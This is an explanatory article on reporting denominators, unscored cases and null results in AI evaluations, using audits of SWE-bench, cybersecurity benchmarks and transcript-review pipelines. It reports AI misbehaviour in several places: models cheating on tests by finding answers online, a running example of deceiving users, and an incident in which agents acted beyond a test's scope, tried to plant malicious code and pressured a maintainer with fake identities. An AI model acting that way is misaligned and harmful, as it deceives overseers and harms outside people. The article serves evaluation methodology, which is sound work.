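# Reporting Denominators and Null Results in AI Model Evaluations

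## The counts behind a reported rate

To test an AI model, evaluators give it a set of inputs, such as exam questions or computer tasks, record its outputs, and apply a rule that labels each output with a verdict like "correct" or "deceptive". Often a person or another program compares the output with a reference, for instance an answer key. The published result is usually a rate, the number of outputs with one verdict divided by the number of outputs that count. The second number, the denominator, affects the rate as much as the first, and evaluators have more freedom in choosing it than readers can tell from the percentage alone.

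Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts of an evaluation. A task is one problem for the model to work on, along with the conditions for counting it as solved. A model may try the same task several times, and each try is called a trial (or run). The complete record of a trial is its transcript. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the performance. It may be code, a human reader, or a second language model, known as a judge.

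### From 400 transcripts to 18 positives

Suppose that evaluators want to know how often a model deceives the people it works for. They collect 400 transcripts but, to save time, read only a random sample of 200. Forty of these end before the model tells the user anything, so only 160 can be judged for deception. Two readers label each of the 160. They disagree on 40 and nobody resolves the disagreements, which leaves 120 transcripts with an agreed label. Of these, 18 are positive, meaning that the model deceived the user.

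A case is the unit that the evaluators count, which in this example is one transcript. The inspected set is the cases that a person or a program examined for the property in question, here 200 of the 400 transcripts. The scorable subset is the inspected cases for which the scoring rule can return a verdict, here 160 transcripts.

Some cases can't be scored, sometimes for mundane reasons. *WebCoderBench* (2026), a benchmark of web pages written by models, includes a measure that divides the number of faulty media items on a page by the total number of media items. The measure is undefined for the many pages that contain no media, and other pages never finish loading.

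A usable label is a reference answer, or a human or model judgement, that is reliable enough to use when counting a scorable case. Of the transcripts, 120 have one. A dropped case is one that belonged to the evaluation but is missing from the denominator of the reported rate. If the evaluators use 120 as the denominator, they drop 280 cases: 200 that nobody read, 40 that broke off and 40 on which the readers disagreed. Papers name these counts differently, and some may use "valid" or "evaluation-eligible" instead of "scorable".

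### Four rates from one set of counts

The 18 positives give four different percentages.

| Calculation | Rate | What it is a rate of |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 120 | 15% | positives among cases with a usable label |
| 18 of 160 | 11.3% | confirmed positives among scorable cases |
| 18 of 200 | 9% | confirmed positives among inspected cases |
| 18 of 400 | 4.5% | confirmed positives among all transcripts produced |

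The 15% is the only rate for which every case in the denominator could have been counted in the numerator. It describes the 120 labelled transcripts without further assumptions, but using it as an estimate for all 400 assumes that the 80 inspected transcripts without a verdict resemble the 120 with one. The random draw justifies generalising from the inspected transcripts to the 200 that nobody read, but it doesn't justify this assumption about the 80. Readers may well disagree most about borderline deception, and a run may break off for a reason connected with what the model was doing. Bounding how far the 80 could move the rate requires a separate calculation.

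The 11.3% rate includes the 40 disputed transcripts in the denominator but not the numerator, which treats them all as honest. Readers confirmed deception in 11.3% of the scorable transcripts, so the rate is defensible as a lower bound on the share that were deceptive, but not as the share itself. The 9% rate is the same kind of lower bound for the inspected set, which has 80 unresolved transcripts instead of 40.

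The 4.5% is the worst of the four figures because it mostly reflects how many transcripts the evaluators read. Had they read 100 transcripts instead of 200 and found 9 positives, the same calculation would have given about 2.3% for the same model. The evaluators can accurately report that readers confirmed deception in 18 of 400 transcripts, 200 of which nobody read, but it does not follow that the model deceives users 4.5% of the time.

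The evaluators may have wanted a rate other than these four. They might count a run that breaks off before the model reports anything as honest, because nobody was deceived. If the disputed transcripts resemble the labelled ones, about 24 of the 160 scorable transcripts are deceptive, and 24 of 200 is 12%, which is not in the table. The right percentage depends on the target quantity, which is the exact rate the evaluation is meant to estimate, including how refusals, failures and cheating count. In this example, the target quantity could be the share of all this model's runs, with these instructions and tools, in which it deceives the user, counting broken-off runs as honest.

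The way refusals are counted can change a score substantially. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) reports that the image generator Ideogram 4 has an average coverage score over six groups of items of 63.5% when refusals are scored as zero and 68.1% when they are left out. Only the score for short English items changes, from 44.9% to 72.4%. In the total pooled over all images, the same refusals change the score by half a percentage point (55.0% against 55.5%), because that total does not weight the six groups equally. Scoring refusals as zero measures what a user gets per request, while leaving them out measures only the pictures that the system agrees to draw.

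Defining the target quantity also requires specifying which cases the rate is meant to cover. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one percentage without saying which they mean. The percentage may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs because an estimate of generalized accuracy must also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

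### When the labels themselves are wrong

So far every label has been correct. Two numbers describe how far a judge, or any other detection method, falls short of that. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that it finds, and specificity is the share of true negatives that it correctly passes. A judge that flags 80 out of 100 deceptive transcripts has a sensitivity of 80%. If it passes 95 out of 100 honest ones, its specificity is 95%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard relation between what such a judge reports and what is true:

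judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose this judge, rather than the two readers, had labelled the 120 transcripts, of which 16 were actually deceptive and 104 honest. On average it would correctly flag 12.8 of the 16 and wrongly flag 5.2 of the 104, for a total of 18. The reported rate would be 15%, while the true rate is 13.3%. About five of the 18 flagged transcripts would be honest, so "at least 9% of the inspected transcripts" would no longer be a reliable lower bound either.

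*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the raw judged rate is generally biased in this way. Correcting it starts with calibration cases that both people and the judge have labelled. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, also tells evaluators in its *Best Practice* guide (2026) to validate judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

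### The order of the stages and the unit of the count

Evaluations need not follow the example's order of transcripts, inspection, scoring and labels. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the labels exist before any model has answered, so evaluators can check them first. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, started with 1,237 mathematics questions and deleted the correct option from each to test whether models would decline to answer. The test makes sense only if no correct option is left, so they checked the items and discarded 119, leaving 1,118. Of the discarded items, 47 had label errors and 72 had another option that could also pass as correct. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots; the key gave 1:04, and 15:60 was also an option.

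Cases lost in this way affect a rate just as later losses do. With the correct option still present, GPT-5-mini scored 92.3% over the 1,237 original questions and 97.5% over the 1,118.

Cases can also disappear between the run and the first reading. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) filter out empty and incomplete runs while building their database, which leaves 1,247 transcripts. An evaluator who inspected all 1,247 could truthfully claim to have read the whole database without knowing what the discarded runs contained. Readers can see where such a gap might be if the counts are listed in the order the losses happened, as in the flow diagram of patients in a medical trial.

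The unit can also change, sometimes within one report. Dubois and colleagues describe a test on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security tasks, with ten independent runs of each, or 400 runs in total. If the model refuses to continue in 20 runs, it refuses in 5% of runs. If those runs are on 20 different tasks, it refuses at least once on half of the tasks, but if they are all ten runs of two tasks, it refuses on only 5% of tasks. Each run also contains many separate actions, so the 20 refusals might be a very small share of all actions. Anthropic gives a related calculation, in which an agent that succeeds in 75% of single trials succeeds in all of three trials only about 42% of the time. The first figure is a share of single trials and the second is a share of sets of three, so a reader can't interpret either percentage without knowing the unit.

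### Negative and not scored

A case is negative only if someone examined it and found, under the scoring rule, that the property was absent. Recording an unscored case as negative reports a result that nobody obtained. In the running example, 18 of the 120 labelled transcripts are positive and 102 are negative. The other 280 transcripts were not labelled, so they don't count as negatives.

In *WORTH Benchmark*, Zou and Xu (2026) had models read mystery stories, pick out the key clues and name the culprits. Of 70 runs, 67 were scorable. Two of the other three cited sentences that do not exist in the story, and one listed its choices in a form that could not be read as valid. Zou and Xu excluded all three instead of scoring them as zero. Zeros could have raised some averages, because naming an innocent character loses points and most scorable runs of the second story finished below zero. Kimi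 K3 averaged −8.0 over its four scorable runs of that story. A zero for the fifth would have raised its average to −6.4, level with GLM-5.3, while the same treatment would have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro from 5.0 to 4.0.

There is also a reason to count unreadable replies as wrong: they fail the user, so leaving them out overstates the model's performance. Kim and Jung count a completed reply with no readable answer as wrong when they measure accuracy on the original questions. When they measure how often a model abstains, they drop such replies from the denominator and report them separately. This seems right, because an unreadable reply doesn't give the correct answer, but it contains neither an abstention nor a choice of option. How these replies are counted makes a sizable difference for a weak model. GPT-4.1-nano gave no readable answer in about 12% of its replies to the original questions,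 and its accuracy was 78.1% with those replies counted as wrong. Kim and Jung's figures imply about 89% over the readable replies alone.

The reason a score is missing matters. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against Australian clinical policy, excludes 38 of 7,952 results as unscored. Six are replies that the scoring program could not parse, which the paper rightly calls real model behaviour. Four are provider-side timeouts or rejected requests, which give no information about what the model knows. The other 28 come from one item that contained an outdated clause. Counting the parse failures in the main condition as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%.

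A difference of that size can reorder a ranking when models are close. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a test on the traditional Chinese system of Bazi, Kimi-K3 leads and Qwen3.8-Max is third when invalid responses count as wrong. Qwen3.8-Max leads when only valid responses count. The paper does not treat the second ordering as a replacement leaderboard, because it covers only the requests that reached the model through the gateway.

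When an evaluation finds no events, the number of usable cases determines how much that null result rules out. If the true rate of deception were 15%, an evaluation with five usable transcripts would find no deception about 44% of the time, while one with 120 would almost never miss it entirely. An upper limit on the rate must therefore be based on the number of usable transcripts, not the 400 produced.

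## Stating which cases were inspected

A rate needs to be accompanied by the number of cases that existed, the number examined, who or what examined them, and how the evaluators chose which to examine. For the 400 transcripts in the earlier example, it is enough to write that the evaluation produced 400 transcripts and two readers examined a random sample of 200 for deception. The statement should include what the readers were looking for, because a transcript read for deception may not have been checked for cheating. How much of each transcript they read also matters. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at only the start and end of some transcripts to get through more of them, which is sensible for a first look, but a reader who skips the middle can't report what it contains.

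Unless evaluators inspected every case, how they chose cases determines what readers can conclude about the rest. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of fault and recorded a verdict on all 120 combinations. They found the fault in 34 and state that they inspected the other 86 without finding it. Without that statement, readers could not tell whether those 86 had been inspected.

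A random sample can be used to estimate the rate among the uninspected cases, with a margin of error that can be calculated. If readers find deception in 20 of 200 randomly drawn transcripts, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 15%. (Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples.) The interval is nearly the same whether the sample came from 10,000 transcripts or 100,000. But the sample has to be drawn from the full list. The first 200 transcripts to finish are not a random sample, because short runs finish first.

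Evaluators often read only the cases that a classifier has flagged. This shows them how often a flag is right and gives a minimum number of true cases in the whole set, but it doesn't show what the classifier missed. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in cybersecurity tests by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but when they read transcripts they found clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword. They advise evaluators whose automated detector reports only detections to also read a sample of the cases it didn't flag.

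Evaluators may also deliberately oversample failures or a rare, important kind of case. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations, 50 of them about a crisis, and the evaluators read all 50 along with a random 50 of the other 950. They find a harmful reply in 20 of the crisis conversations and one of the others. The raw rate is 21%, which is far too high for the whole set. Each non-crisis conversation they read represents 19, so they estimate that 20 + 19 = 39 of the 1,000 conversations contain a harmful reply, or 3.9%. This correction works only because the evaluators know what fraction of each group they read. If they instead pick whatever looks suspicious, they don't have that fraction, so the sample can help them find mistakes but can't be used to estimate a population rate.

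### The two SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench is a collection of programming problems taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 it had concluded that many of the 500 were unsound, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One problem's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that names the function differently fails. Another problem's description covers only one of the three bugs that its tests check for.

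People often repeat this audit's finding that at least 59.4% of the problems were flawed. The denominator is the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised, so the inspection was thorough. The percentage corresponds to 82 problems: 49 with tests that require a particular implementation, 26 with tests for unrequested features, and seven with other faults.

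OpenAI chose the 138 audited problems because they were hard to pass, and a test that rejects correct code is hard to pass. The 59.4% rate therefore can't be extended to the whole benchmark, where it would mean 297 of the 500 problems were flawed. The share for the whole set could be anywhere from 16.4% (82 of 500), if none of the other 362 problems has a flaw, to 88.8% (444 of 500), if all of them do.

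The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of the range, at least for tests that reject correct fixes, since o3 consistently solved the other 362 problems. Still, a pass doesn't prove that a problem is sound. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. Tests can also be so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. Problems with that fault would tend to be among the 362 that o3 consistently solved, which the engineers did not read.

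OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. This time the denominator is the whole set, but people reviewed only the 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter. The filter checked all 731 tasks using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. The 286 flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, which gave 249 (34.1%).

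Both percentages count the other 445 tasks as sound only because the filter did not flag them, and OpenAI describes no closer review of any of them. If the engineers' verdicts on the flagged tasks are right, the inspected cases alone would allow the share of broken tasks to be anywhere from 34.1% to 94.9%. The estimate of about 30% is below that minimum. The upper end is not believable, but that judgment depends on trusting the filter, and OpenAI gives no figure for how many broken tasks the filter misses.

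The engineers followed good practice by judging each flagged task before consulting the automated analysis. A smaller doubt remains, because the filter had flagged every task on their list, and engineers who knew this may have looked harder for faults. Including some unflagged tasks would have tested for this and measured what the filter misses.

The figures of 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified and "about 30%" for SWE-bench Pro have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. On a common denominator the order reverses, with reviewers confirming faults in 16.4% of Verified and in 27.4% or 34.1% of Pro. These last three figures don't establish that Pro is worse, because all of them are minimums and OpenAI selected the tasks for close reading in different ways.

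### Wrong labels in cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues faced a similar problem with answer keys. Their eight benchmarks contain 48,662 questions, too many to check by hand, so they compared the keys with answers from ten models. They flagged a question if at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same answer and the key had a different one, which left 1,140 flagged questions.

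A program built on GPT-5.4 then looked up 998 of the flagged questions in authoritative sources, such as public databases of software vulnerabilities. It found the key wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653 (65.4%). In another 16 cases both the key and the models were wrong, and 91 remained uncertain. In one confirmed error, the key gives 60 bytes as the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload, while most models answered 52. Two people checked a sample of 50 of the program's verdicts and, after settling their differences, confirmed 46.

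Berriche and colleagues report 23.8% as the precision of the flagging, meaning the share of flagged questions whose labels were actually wrong. They decline to extend this figure to the full benchmarks because the questions were chosen for model disagreement rather than at random. Applying it to all 48,662 questions would imply more than 11,000 wrong labels, whereas the program confirmed 238.

Precision also depends on where the evaluators set the threshold. At least three quarters of the models agreed on 405 of the flagged questions, and all agreed on 84. If Berriche and colleagues had checked only those 84, precision would probably have been higher, even with the same benchmark labels. The mix of benchmarks also matters. Two benchmarks, AthenaBench and SecEval, account for 1,011 of the 1,140 flags, and one has none. That benchmark's answer key may still contain wrong labels, because the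 filter can't detect a wrong label if the models give the same wrong answer or if their answers vary widely.

The 238 confirmed errors amount to about 0.5% of all questions in the collection, or slightly more with the 16 cases in which both sides were wrong. This is a minimum, subject to the program's own mistakes. Nobody checked 142 of the flagged questions or any of the 47,522 unflagged ones. Estimating the benchmarks' error rate would require checking a random sample of these unchecked questions.

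### Sampling the unflagged cases

Two-stage sampling combines a search for suspicious cases with a random sample of the rest. Suppose an evaluation produces 10,000 transcripts and a classifier flags 200 as possibly deceptive. People read all 200 and confirm deception in 50. They also read a random sample of 300 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts and find deception in 3.

| Group | Transcripts | Read | Confirmed | Estimated total |
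|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 9,800 | 300 | 3 | 98 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 53 | 148 |

Among the unflagged transcripts, 3 of 300 is 1%, and 1% of 9,800 is 98. Adding the 50 from the flagged group gives the estimate:

50 + 9,800 × (3 ÷ 300) = 148 deceptive transcripts, or about 1.5% of 10,000

A careless report of the same work could give a very different number. The 50 confirmed cases are 25% of the flagged transcripts, but that is the classifier's precision. They are 0.5% of all transcripts, but this figure treats every unflagged transcript as honest, and the readers found three that weren't. Pooling all the transcripts that people read gives 53 of 500, or 10.6%, but that rate depends as much on how the evaluators divided their reading time between flagged and unflagged transcripts as on what the model did.

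The estimate of 148 is rough. People read every flagged transcript, so the sampling error comes entirely from the 300 unflagged transcripts they sampled, where they found three cases. Each of those cases represents about 33 transcripts, so the estimate would have been 115 if they had found two and 181 if they had found four. An exact 95% interval for 3 of 300 runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 284 of the unflagged transcripts. Adding the 50 flagged cases gives a range of 70 to 334, or 0.7% to 3.3% of all transcripts. The usual shortcut of two standard errors either side would give about 35 to 261, but the lower end is impossible because the readers have already confirmed 53 cases.

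If one of the three positives in the unflagged sample was a reader's error, correcting it lowers the estimate by 33, whereas correcting an error in the flagged group changes it by one. It therefore makes sense to have a second person check every positive in the unflagged sample, and more than one person read the negatives there if time allows. Dubois and colleagues recommend that readers not know what the scanner decided, which in this design means shuffling the two groups together.

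Reading 500 transcripts at random, with no classifier, would have measured the rate about as well, with a standard error of 54 transcripts against 56 for the two-stage design. The classifier here flags only about a third of the deceptive transcripts (50 of an estimated 148), so most of them have to be found by chance. A better classifier would reduce the error by leaving fewer cases in the unflagged group. The two-stage design does provide 53 confirmed examples to study, whereas 500 random transcripts would contain about seven. It also gives an estimate of the classifier's sensitivity, 34%, with an interval of roughly 15% to 71%.

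The method would suit SWE-bench Verified. If engineers had also reviewed a random 60 of the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, and had found three flawed, the estimate for the whole set would be about 100 flawed problems, or 20%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 26%. Without that review, the share of flawed problems could be anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%.

### How CAISI and AISI review transcripts

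AI agents use tools and work through many steps, so their transcripts can be very long, and evaluators increasingly have other models read them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built a tool that uses a model to search its past evaluations for cheating. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that the center had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript.

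The tool gives each reviewing model the transcript, the original score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric. The rubric lists the kinds of cheating the benchmark is prone to, with examples of what to include and exclude, and has an "other" category for anything unforeseen. The reviewer names any category that applies, gives a confidence from 1 to 10, justifies it, and cites the relevant messages. CAISI averages the confidence scores of three reviewing models and reports detections that average at least 5. It found that the tool identified shortcuts more reliably when the reviewers could compare the transcript with the intended solution.

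A report based on this tool should give the cut-off along with the number of transcripts. A transcript with confidences of 9, 3 and 2 averages 4.7, so it would not count as a detection even though one reviewer was nearly certain. If people read only the detections, the evaluation has the same gap as the SWE-bench Pro audit, because models have inspected every transcript but people have inspected only those the models agreed on.

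Comparing counts between models also requires the number of runs. On Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security tasks, CAISI identified three instances in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer online, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models it lists. The number of runs per task varied between models, so these counts alone don't establish which model did this at a higher rate. If GPT-5 had five runs of each task and o3 had one, the rates would be 3 of 200 (1.5%) and 1 of 40 (2.5%), and o3's would be higher. The counts also include only solved tasks, so they leave out failed attempts to find an answer online.

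The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works in a similar way. Its open-source tool Inspect Scout, built with the company Meridian Labs, can run scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises evaluators to read at least a few transcripts themselves before designing a scanner, and to check a subset of the scanner's results against verified answers afterwards. This advice draws on the paper by Dubois and colleagues, to which CAISI contributed practices from its own reviews.

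In a July 2026 analysis of cheating, AISI used a model to label whole transcripts and individual actions. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it misses. AISI asks readers to treat the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances. That is reasonable if false positives are rare, since each one raises the measured rate. The estimate of misses may also be too low, because people tend to find the obvious cases, and a monitor that catches those may still miss subtler ones.

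### Actions, runs and incidents

Counting the transcripts AISI labelled gives a different number from counting the actions it labelled. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a test in which agents attempted a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond the test's scope and were directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

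The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, so 8.2% of runs had at least one. Dividing 19 by 122 gives an average of about 0.16 unsanctioned actions per run. It does not give a share of 15.6%, because the 19 counts actions and the 122 counts runs.

Even the 8.2% figure combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the overall percentage would probably have been higher without any change in the models' behaviour.

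These denominators are meaningful because AISI reviewed the full set of runs. The investigation began with one security alert about data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network, which staff soon traced to a run with a malicious code submission. If they had stopped there, they would have known of one bad run and had no basis for a rate. Instead, they combined automated scanning of the transcripts with expert reading across all 122 runs. Reviewers therefore looked for unsanctioned actions in the other 112 runs and found none, although AISI does not say how many of those an expert read in full.

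AISI also warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. An ordinary confidence interval around 9 of 43 would be too narrow because it assumes that runs do not affect one another.

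## Handling cases that cannot be scored

Inspecting a case doesn't guarantee a verdict on it. The model may refuse the request, reply in a form the scoring program can't read, return nothing, or run out of time. A server may fail before the model receives the question, or the judge may fail after the model has answered. When a model cheats, the program does return a verdict, often "correct", but evaluators have reason not to accept it.

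Evaluators can count a case that cannot be scored as a failure, exclude it from the denominator, report it as a separate outcome, or rerun it. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On the easy question, all ten answers are readable and nine are right. On the hard question, only two answers are readable, and one of those is right.

| Rule for unreadable answers | Calculation | Result |
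|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 10 of 20 | 50% right |
| Exclude | 10 of 12 | 83% right |
| Separate outcome | 10, 2 and 8 of 20 | 50% right, 10% wrong, 40% unreadable |
| Rerun until readable | average of 90% and 50% | 70% right |

All four results correctly describe the same behaviour. A user who asks once gets a right answer 50% of the time. Excluding the unreadable replies gives 83% because ten of the twelve remaining answers are to the easy question. Rerunning them gives the two questions equal weight again, but the resulting 70% applies only to a user willing to ask the hard question about five times to get one readable reply.

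### What each rule measures

The right rule depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure and why the score is missing. The table below shows what each rule measures in a test of ability.

| Reason | Count as failure | Exclude | Separate outcome | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Successes per request | Success on requests the model accepts | How often the model declines | Success for a user who keeps asking |
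| Unparseable output | Ability to answer in the required form | Accuracy of readable answers | Rate of format errors | Accuracy for a user who retries |
| Empty output | Right answers per request | Accuracy when the model replies | Rate of blank replies | Accuracy for a user who retries |
| Timeout | Success within the limit | Success among runs that finish | Share of runs over the limit | Success with a second start |
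| Infrastructure error | Performance of model and service together | Ability of the model, if errors strike at random | Error rate of the service | Ability of the model |
| Judge failure | Nothing useful about the model | Ability on outputs the judge can handle | Failure rate of the judge | Ability, after a new judgement of the same output |
| Cheating | Success by permitted means | Success in runs without cheating | How often the model cheats | Success after a repair to the test |

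Rerunning refused requests can greatly lower the reported refusal rate. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of refusal, only 6.4% of requests are refused on all three of three attempts. Rerunning may suit a test of misuse, since an attacker can keep asking, but it understates how often the model refuses ordinary users.

Excluding timeouts tends to make a test easier, because long tasks are the most likely to hit the time limit. Counting timeouts as failures makes sense if the limit is part of the task, but less sense if evaluators set the limit to save money and then describe the result as what the model can do.

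After an infrastructure error, rerunning the case is usually best because the model never had a proper attempt. Excluding the case is almost as good if errors occur at random, but they may not. A dropped connection is more likely during a long reply, and hard questions often get long replies.

When a judge fails to score a model's output, evaluators can submit the same output to the judge again. If the judge keeps failing, a person can score it instead. This is worth the effort in a safety test because the judge may refuse to assess the most harmful replies, and excluding those would remove the cases the test is supposed to find.

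An evaluation can give abstentions their own score, so that they count as neither successes nor failures. Kim and Jung told models that a correct answer earned four points, an invalid choice lost one and an abstention scored zero. This gives a model an incentive to abstain instead of guessing when it can't determine the answer.

### When a crash passes for good behaviour

Counting unscored cases as failures is conservative in a capability test. It may understate what the model can do, but it doesn't credit the model with work that nobody could verify. A safety test, however, usually looks for something bad, such as deception, and a run that crashes early contains none. A scoring program that checks for deception would then record the crash as honest behaviour.

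Suppose an agent has 100 runs in which it could deceive its user. It crashes in 60 of them and deceives the user in 10 of the other 40. Treating crashes as honest gives a deception rate of 10%, while excluding them gives 25%. If engineers later fixed the crashes and changed nothing else, the first rate might rise to about 25%, and the agent would appear less honest even though only its reliability had changed.

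Refusals are harder to classify. If a test measures whether a model will help build a weapon, refusing is the desired behaviour and should count as a success. But if it measures whether an agent deceives people during legitimate work, an agent that refuses the work has avoided the situation being tested. An agent that refused every task would have a deception rate of zero but would be useless, so the refusal rate should be reported alongside the deception rate.

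Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a network, combine both problems because they measure ability, but a low score is the reassuring result. Counting refusals as failures makes the model look less capable, and anyone who gets around the refusals will have access to an ability that the test didn't record. The rule is therefore to give the model the benefit of the doubt when claiming that it can't do something, but not when claiming that it can.

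Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, did not count unscored trials as good behaviour. Bronder planted a wrong colour code for a named item in the conversation, asked Claude Opus 5 for the item's code, and counted how often the model adopted the wrong one. The model could also abstain. Bronder scored a trial only if the provider returned a valid response whose final answer was exactly one of the allowed words. Bronder left refusals, unexpected tool calls, malformed replies and failed connections unscored, and never recoded them as abstentions or as resistance to the wrong code.

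In one group of 24 trials, an earlier message from the assistant contained the wrong code. Two trials ended in unexpected tool calls and could not be scored, and the model adopted the wrong code in none of the other 22. Bronder reports this as 0 of 22, with a worst case of 2 of 24 if both unscorable trials are counted as adoptions. Recoding them as non-adoptions would have given 0 of 24, which would have looked like a cleaner result with every trial scored.

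For a follow-up, Bronder specified in advance how to count unscorable trials in the main comparison. The hypothesis was that the model would adopt the wrong code more often when the code came from a tool's output than when it came from an assistant's message. Unscorable trials would count as non-adoption in the tool group and as adoption in the assistant-message group, so they could only weaken support for the hypothesis. All 48 trials turned out to be scorable.

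### Two readable answers in a thousand

The choice of denominator rarely matters as much as it did in the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues. They covered ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, open models such as Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6, and four models specialised for security work. They checked the answer keys and examined every step from prompt to final score.

One task in CTI-Bench gives a model the description of a software vulnerability and asks for the standard catalogue code for the underlying type of weakness. The benchmark's released scoring leaves unparseable answers out of the denominator. Gemma-4 gave two parseable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. It therefore scored 100.0% on parseable answers, or 0.2% on all questions.

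Berriche and colleagues also ran the benchmarks with standardised prompts and generation settings, and used a language model to find and judge the answer in each reply. Gemma-4 then scored 70.9% on this task, so as estimates of its ability, the 100% was 29 points too high and the 0.2% was about 71 points too low. Counting unreadable answers as failures was the cautious choice, but it was less accurate here because almost all of those failures came from how the benchmark collected answers.

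The mismatch also distorts comparisons between tasks. SecEval, another of the benchmarks, divides by all questions, and Gemma-4 scored 9.5% on it. A table showing this score beside the 100.0% would suggest that Gemma-4 was far better at one task than the other. With the standardised settings, it scored 78.3% on SecEval and 70.9% on the other benchmark, so it did slightly better on SecEval.

A less extreme case is harder to spot. On a SECURE benchmark task about types of software weakness, the security model Primus-Nemotron got 100.0% of its valid answers right, but only 9.4% of all 964 questions, or about 91. Getting 91 out of 91 right would look like solid evidence to a reader who didn't know about the other 873 questions.

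When the score is a distance and not a simple right or wrong, evaluators who count a missing answer as a failure have to decide how bad a failure it is. AthenaBench asks models to rate the severity of vulnerabilities and converts the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which is the average distance between the model's ratings and the official ones, into a percentage:

score = max(0, 1 − MAD ÷ 7.7) × 100

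The released program drops ratings that it can't parse, which affects nine of the ten models. Berriche and colleagues kept those cases and assigned each the maximum deviation of 10. Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4% to 0.0%, and the median fall was 55.9 points. This penalty is severe because the score reaches zero at an average deviation of 7.7. A model that rated 23% of the vulnerabilities perfectly and gave nothing readable for the rest would also score zero. Publishing the share of unparseable ratings beside the score would distinguish that model from one whose ratings were all badly wrong.

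### Failures that the evaluator caused

In several of the audit's worst results, the model had no real chance to answer. SecEval's program limits each reply to five tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). The service that Berriche and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The program stored the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. Accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With the limit at 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

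A rule for missing answers wouldn't have caught this fault, because the program didn't register any answers as missing. Something similar happened on SECURE, where Primus-Merged, another security model, often repeated the list of options first. The extraction program that Berriche and colleagues reconstructed took the first option letter in the reply, usually the A at the top of the repeated list, and marked it right or wrong. On one of the tasks, 950 of 1,072 replies were explanations or repeated lists. These replies were scored, but they should have been classed as unreadable or passed to a better extraction program.

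RedSage-Bench stops generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning contains a line break, so generation stopped before the answer and returned empty text. The model scored 0.0%. After Berriche and colleagues removed the stopping rule, left enough room for the reasoning and stripped it out before looking for the answer, the model scored 85.9%.

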